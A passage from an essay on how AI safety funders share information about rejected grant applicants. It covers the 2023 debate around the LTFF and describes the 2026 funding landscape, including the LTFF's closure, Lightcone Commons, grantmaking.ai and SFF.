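| The applicant received an earlier grant | Not covered | Share, unless the funder promised anonymity |

They agreed that a funder shouldn't pass on the bare fact that a proposal missed its bar. This keeps other funders from adopting that funder's taste, but it also means they can't tell whether the first funder considered and rejected the proposal or never received it.

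Tiresias was willing to share a funder's first-hand observations. Linch's list depends mostly on what the second funder could find out on its own. If the research from an earlier grant is public, another AI safety funder can read it and form its own view, so the first funder's opinion adds little except pressure to agree. But if the output is private, that opinion may be the only one available.

They disagreed most over outside experts. Tiresias wanted each funder to find its own, perhaps new ones, to get a second opinion instead of repeating the first. Linch doubted that other funders had the time or investigative ability to do this. He gave the fictional example of an applicant who claims that an approach to asteroid risks is novel when specialists know it is standard. Another applicant might list papers in top journals, when everyone in that field knows that the journals are easy to get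 into and that the best work appears at conferences or in books. He said he would be sad, but not too surprised, to learn that one of his own past grants had gone to someone like this. They may have disagreed partly because Tiresias was thinking of a report that somebody had performed badly in a job, while Linch was thinking of facts about a field that an outsider could easily miss.

Linch's rules on confidences could produce an unfair result. If an applicant told him in confidence that a family tragedy had kept them from finishing a project, he would keep that secret. But he would share a poor opinion of an earlier grant whose output was private. A funder that followed both rules could tell a colleague that the grant produced nothing and leave out the reason. It should either say nothing about the failure or ask the applicant for permission to explain it.

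A funder can protect a source who hasn't agreed to wider sharing by passing on its judgement about conduct without the information behind it. But the second funder then can't evaluate the evidence or tell whether two warnings come from the same person.

### What applicants know and say

Tristan Williams proposed a simpler approach, which was to ask the applicants. Application forms would include a standard question about whether another funder had rejected the project or a similar one, and which funder it was. He thought applicants would mostly be honest in such a high-trust community.

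The commenter zchuang believed that the LTFF's form already did some of this by asking about current, past and attempted funding from Open Philanthropy. zchuang thought people generally disclose refusals because the community is small and an applicant has more to lose than gain by hiding one. Linch had written in the post that rejected applicants sometimes don't tell other funders. Both could be right if people answer truthfully when asked but don't volunteer bad news. A private donor who meets an applicant at a conference has no form and would have to remember to ask.

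Linch liked the idea of a standard question with a set list of funders, but thought it might be hard to decide which ones to include. A refusal from the US National Science Foundation means little to the LTFF, he said, while one from Lightspeed might matter. Applicants' answers would also name the funder without giving its reason, because most applicants were never told it in any detail.

A commenter called weeatquince asked whether rejected applicants received anything like the short explanations in Linch's post. If they did, other funders could ask to see them. Weeatquince had been asked about other applications before, and had repeated the feedback and said which parts seemed right and which didn't. This gives the next funder both the criticism and the applicant's reply without a private channel between funders.

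Linch answered that in most cases like those in the post, the LTFF did not give reasons in that much detail. He was "a bit sad" about this but thought it was probably the right call. He had once written fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant but was dissuaded from sending it, for reasons he didn't describe but later thought were probably right. He would have loved to give more feedback with about three times the capacity, but he put eight other tasks first, including finding a new chair, answering applicants faster, getting more people to look at each grant, and giving feedback to the most promising applicants.

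Weeatquince was also uncomfortable with funders telling each other things that they wouldn't tell the applicant. A rule against this would work well for many disagreements about research. If a scientist has told a funder that a project isn't new, the applicant might be able to show that the scientist misunderstood it. The rule would work badly for reports of interpersonal harm, where even a vague description could reveal who complained. An exception for those cases would protect complainants, but it would also give applicants the least chance to correct the most damaging claims.

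### Doing more in public

Chen had in mind a more open version of Alexander's channel, which anyone could read but only grantmakers could post in, to keep the discussion useful. He said that 97% of the time he would be happy to share his thoughts with the applicant and the rest of the world. The other 3% presumably includes much of what other funders most need to know.

Manifund thinks that early, favorable public comments by two of its regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more money from SFF. But a grantmaker has far less to gain from publishing criticism than praise, so readers of an open channel might see plenty of endorsements and have to guess what silence meant.

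The same difficulty affects a public list that the commenter Mckiev proposed to the LTFF in the September thread. It would show the projects that the fund would have supported if it had enough money, ideally with scores. Parikh asked whether donors would need to identify the projects or only see what kinds there were, and Mckiev wanted real projects that donors could fund directly. The list would separate good projects refused for lack of money from those refused on merit. But anyone who knew that a project had applied could read its absence from the list as a bad sign, so the list would also reveal some of the LTFF's unfavourable opinions.

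Dawn Drescher favoured public information by default. On her platform, AI Safety Impact Markets, a project posts one standard application instead of a different one for each funder, and anyone can criticise it in public. Donors earn a score based on later evaluations of what the projects produce, so someone who backs a good project early gains credit. Henri Thunberg, who brought up the platform in the thread, hoped this would reward funders for backing projects that others had wrongly rejected.

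Drescher said most people she had talked to didn't mind the risk to their reputation, because they wanted feedback and funders rarely gave it. (People who talk to the founder of a public funding platform may be unusually comfortable with publicity.) She also thought a public reason could help an applicant. If a funder announced that it had refused a project only because it couldn't find an expert to assess it, others would no longer suspect something worse.

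She also imagined people with local knowledge correcting false rumours. If an applicant was rumoured to be a drug addict, a long-term flatmate could make a symbolic donation and explain that the applicant only took tiny doses of LSD. The flatmate would then earn credit as an early donor. Many applicants would probably not want either the rumour or the correction on a funding website.

Drescher considers misconduct the more worrying problem for her platform. Scores based on output can penalise weak research or a failure to publish, but someone who mistreats colleagues may still produce good papers. She was considering a "whistle-blowing" tab for anonymous comments, and her organisation, GoodX, could step in if it learned of bad actors. Anonymous posting would protect witnesses but also make unverified accusations public, which funders were trying to avoid by keeping their reasons private.

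### Paying only one's own part

Funders could also pay for projects together, which wouldn't require them to share their reasons. This suggestion came from a commenter whom Thunberg addressed as Joel and who had been giving open feedback on Manifund, almost certainly the regrantor Joel Becker. He had asked GPT-4 how philanthropists could deal with adverse selection and found most of its answers obvious or unhelpful, but he thought this one had some merit. If every project applies to the same funders and can make do with part of its budget, each funder can pay only its own part. One funder's mistake then does less damage, and nobody has to reveal private information, though funders may learn something from another funder's decision not to pay.

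Suppose two of the made-up funders from the earlier example, who each approve 70% of good projects and 20% of weak ones, independently judge every application. If one approval is enough for full funding, 91% of good projects and 36% of weak ones are fully funded. If each funder instead pays half the requested amount for each project it approves, good projects get on average 70% of what they asked for and weak ones 20%. With 300 good and 700 weak projects of equal size, paying half raises the share of money going to good projects from 52% to 60%, but those projects receive about a quarter less in total.

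How much that loss matters depends on the project. A researcher can work for six months instead of twelve, but half a conference budget may not pay for a conference. Projects that only one funder appreciates would suffer most, and the chance to find such projects was one of the main arguments for having many funders. Partial payment is also less effective at limiting damage than at limiting wasted money, because a small grant can be enough to start something harmful.

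Funders would also have to agree on each one's share of the costs. Stein-Perlman, in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, calls cost-sharing "messy" and says he doesn't know how funders should do it. He thinks matching each other's money can be fine, and that it is often clear who should pay because funders have different niches. He also thinks it is generally uncooperative for a funder to hold back in the hope that someone else will pay.

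## How do AI safety funders share information in 2026?

In 2023, a donor who wanted to know whether anyone had already declined to fund a small AI safety project could start by asking the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). In August 2026, the fund's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back and closing it.

Caleb Parikh, who appears to have written the post, gave his own reasons and said the other managers might disagree with some of them. He said many other funders now made grants in the same areas. He doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to learn any field deeply, and he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable. Some of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, companies or work close to policy, created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism,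 which houses EA Funds.

The LTFF had already shrunk before it closed. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November, lists 20 LTFF grants worth $1.2 million in 2025, compared with 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024. The fund had about $3.7 million left at closure. Roughly $2.8 million of that is going to existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million is a starting grant for the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened to replace the LTFF.

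Lowe Lundin, who used to lead AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time. EA Funds describes the fund's grants as early-stage, fast and tolerant of failure. Most will be below $150,000, and EA Funds expects a few big successes to make up for many grants that achieve little, much as Austin Chen argued in 2023. It plans to explain a selection of the grants in quarterly reports, but the plan doesn't cover refusals. The fund had not published any grants by 1 November.

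Parikh wanted a new name because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Much of what the fund knew about past applicants is probably in those people's heads too. A new funder can still ask them, since Parikh is advising the new fund and some of the managers will keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an LTFF spin-off.

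### The other funders

Manifund's figures for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion for AI safety, compared with about $570 million in 2025. These are rough estimates that count some money twice, and several are targets.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly its own research, some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No application route for AI safety |
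| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Own research, occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Own research, answers few proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet launched | $45M | Open applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No open application |
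| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Calls for proposals |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Open applications |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | $10M | Open applications |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Open applications |
| Transformative AI Fund (LTFF in 2025) | $1.2M | $4M | Open applications |

The six funders with general open applications account for about $142 million, or 8% of the expected total. A project without a grant may therefore never have been able to apply to the funders with most of the money. Its lack of funding is then weaker evidence that anyone rejected it, although a funder that does its own research may have considered the project and passed without telling anyone.

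Funders also make small grants much faster now. BlueDot, which began as a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. The LTFF made a little over 820 in nine years. BlueDot decides on its grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average, which leaves little time to ask other funders about an applicant.

### How Lightcone Commons works

Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It adapts the method that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to divide money among projects.

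Applicants fill in four sections, on the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the logistics, and can edit them after submission. The platform also imported recent applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and those from the LTFF whose applicants had agreed to sharing. Staff give each application initial star ratings.

Evaluators then rank projects in the order they would fund them, and mark the point at which more money for one project would do less good than money for the next. They don't have to read every application or explain their rankings, though Habryka strongly encourages explanations. By November there were 15 evaluators, including Habryka, Parikh, Lundin, Scott Alexander and Zach Stein-Perlman. An evaluator earns 2% of the money funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%.

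Funders can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. They can choose projects themselves, follow one or more evaluators, or both. When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one funder is giving $10 million and would pay up to $100,000 towards a project, while another is giving $5 million and would pay up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. The first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000.

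Every funder has to approve its final list before the round ends. A funder that then fails to pay within two months can't take part again. For projects that can't wait, funders can give "direct grantors" a budget to spend immediately. The next round repays that budget from whatever it allocates to the same project.

Habryka first expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By November the estimate was about $45 million. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the grants are final and released a report on them. One grant went to Manifold Markets, which was Chen's example in the 2023 debate. Manifold said that funders had jointly agreed to give it $275,000.

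If all $45 million went through evaluators at the full fee, they would earn $900,000 in total. An evaluator whom funders trust with $1 million earns $20,000 whichever projects receive it, so the fee gives no direct reason to praise weak projects. It doesn't directly pay for warnings either, but an evaluator who explains what is wrong with a popular project may win more trust and therefore get more money to direct.

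### grantmaking.ai

Grantmaking.ai is a more public platform. Projects and organisations have profiles where people can post comments and endorsements. Reviewers can also write private comments, which funders can ask to see.

*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced the site's first round in summer 2026, offering grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Anton Makiievskyi supplied the money, Manifund distributed it, and Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch reviewed applications. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to grant as they chose. Recipients had to promise brief public updates every quarter. If they do publish them, later funders can see when a grant has produced nothing. In 2023, only the LTFF could have known this about some of its grants.

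According to Manifund, the round funded 33 of 581 applications, with an average grant of about $30,000. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications and the platform screened out 143. If all 33 winners had been endorsed, 58 endorsed projects received no money.

A donor learns very little from knowing only that a project was rejected in this round. If 30% of the applications were good, as in the earlier worked example, and all 33 grants went to good ones, about 26% of the 548 remaining projects would still be good. A donor would learn much more from knowing that a project was one of the 58, or one of the 143. Mckiev wanted the LTFF to publish roughly this kind of information in 2023.

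Manifund found no announcement of a second round by November.

### Finding out about an earlier refusal

Funders on Lightcone Commons can see how each evaluator ranked the projects, unless the evaluator has restricted access, and can often read why. From the second round, evaluators will also be able to see earlier comments on returning applicants if the commenters made them widely visible. This is a big improvement on 2023, when a private donor had to guess whom to email.

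Evaluators can still miss earlier rejections. They don't have to read every application, so a project missing from an evaluator's list may have been rejected or never opened. The four required sections have no obvious place for earlier refusals, which Tristan Williams had wanted every application form to ask about. The LTFF handed over its live applications, but neither its closing post nor the launch post says that it also handed over its scores, notes or records of older refusals. Parikh and Habryka could add what they remember as evaluators, but only if they noticed the name.

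Donors can learn even less about refusals from public grant records. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, shows who has funded a project, but a project that five funders rejected looks the same there as one that never applied.

Donors outside Lightcone Commons may be worse off than before. Habryka asks funders to join only if they have a substantial chance of distributing at least $50,000 in the coming round, and applicants can't see the evaluations. A smaller donor who meets an applicant in November could easily be considering a project that fifteen evaluators have already had the chance to recommend. The donor won't know this unless the applicant mentions it or an evaluator has published their ranking. As the platform gets better at finding good projects, the remaining ones will be worse on average.

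Grantmaking.ai is easier for this donor to use, since most of each application is public. But people have the same reasons as in 2023 to avoid criticising applicants in public, and the more candid comments are probably private.

### Warnings about conduct

An evaluator on Lightcone Commons can limit a note to particular people, so a warning can reach a funder without going to everybody, as Alexander had wanted from a private Slack channel. But a funder can also read every evaluation it has access to and still miss the most important one. Habryka expects evaluators to restrict more of their notes as the number of funders grows, so this problem may get worse.

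An evaluator who can't share their concerns about a project at all can leave it off their list. This protects funders who follow that evaluator without revealing anything confidential. But funders who follow someone else may still fund the project, because the platform lets nobody veto another funder's grant. The platform may refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can still pay directly.

Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* also tells applicants to leave out highly sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them for it, on agreed terms. The same page warns that funders and evaluators may show an application to outside referees. That makes it easier to get expert opinions like those Linch sought when an applicant claimed to be doing original research. But the launch post describes no procedure for testing an accusation against an applicant or giving them a chance to answer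 it. The lack of such a procedure was one of Yellow's main objections to private sharing.

Funders can explain their decisions more easily when the evidence is already public. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation for a grant to one researcher and said publicly that it objected to his public statements. It could say so because it had no witness to protect. Most of the conduct problems on Linch's list would be harder to explain publicly.

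The private channel that Linch said funders were working on in 2023 may have been meant for such cases. Neither the LTFF's closing post nor the Lightcone Commons launch post mentions it, and there appears to be no public record that anyone built it. It could still exist, since a private channel might well leave no public record, but a new donor who hasn't heard of it can't ask to join.

### Sharing mistakes as well as information

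Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can see each other's rankings by default. An evaluator who knows the subject can correct the others, but a confident early opinion may also sway people who would have judged better alone. A commenter named Ethan raised this worry about grantmaking.ai and suggested collecting reviewers' first impressions privately before they read the discussion. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding private reviews and scores from other reviewers but decided against it for the first round.

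There are also fewer separate opinions than funders. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. He is also funding $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is funding the other $34 million of the SFF round and offered Lightcone Commons $10 million. Lundin runs one fund and evaluates for the platform, as does Parikh. These people can disagree, and both donors delegate many decisions, but refusals from SFF, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund shouldn't count as three independent ones.

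A commenter on the LTFF's closing post pointed out another kind of shared bias. Lightcone had waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid a conflict of interest, but the commenter thought choosing who gets the grants posed a more important conflict, since in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

Lightcone Commons has some protection against everyone wrongly refusing the same project. Funders can bring their own evaluators, and an unusual project needs only one supporter with money. But a harmful project also needs only one such supporter, which makes it hard to stop. If 15 evaluators each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of them recommended it. That chance should be lower if evaluators write down their objections, read each other's, and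 take them seriously.

In 2026, SFF tried a more collective check by inviting nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants that might do significant harm as well as good. The company that runs SFF's process says that the panel never had a veto and that the company's earlier messages wrongly suggested it did. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some projects they had recommended did not go forward.

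### Donors from the AI companies

Many more people may soon face these choices. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's stock-market listing in November would make many of its employees millionaires. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

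In September, before the listing, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but even a small part would be large for the field, which had received under $5 billion in total philanthropic funding by mid-2026, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

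The newcomers have few experienced people to advise them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work. Dividing Manifund's total for 2026 among them gives roughly $30 million to $60 million each. Nobody seems to have estimated how many new donors will choose grants themselves, and some will give to a fund instead. Habryka advises donors who join Lightcone Commons without an evaluator they already trust to allow about 10 hours to find one, or 50 hours to choose projects directly, which people with demanding jobs at an AI company may not have.

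If money is no longer as short as it was in 2023, good projects should find funding sooner, and a larger share of those still looking will be ones that somebody examined and thought weak. Someone answering a question under grantmaking.ai's launch post, apparently an organiser, already thought that great applicants were scarcer than money. But grantmaking.ai's round left about 58 endorsed projects unfunded, which suggests that this wasn't yet true of small grants.

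The money may not last, either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so established funders could run short at the same time as the new donors. Good projects would then lose their funding along with weak ones, as happened after FTX collapsed, and donors could infer much less about a project's quality from its lack of a grant.
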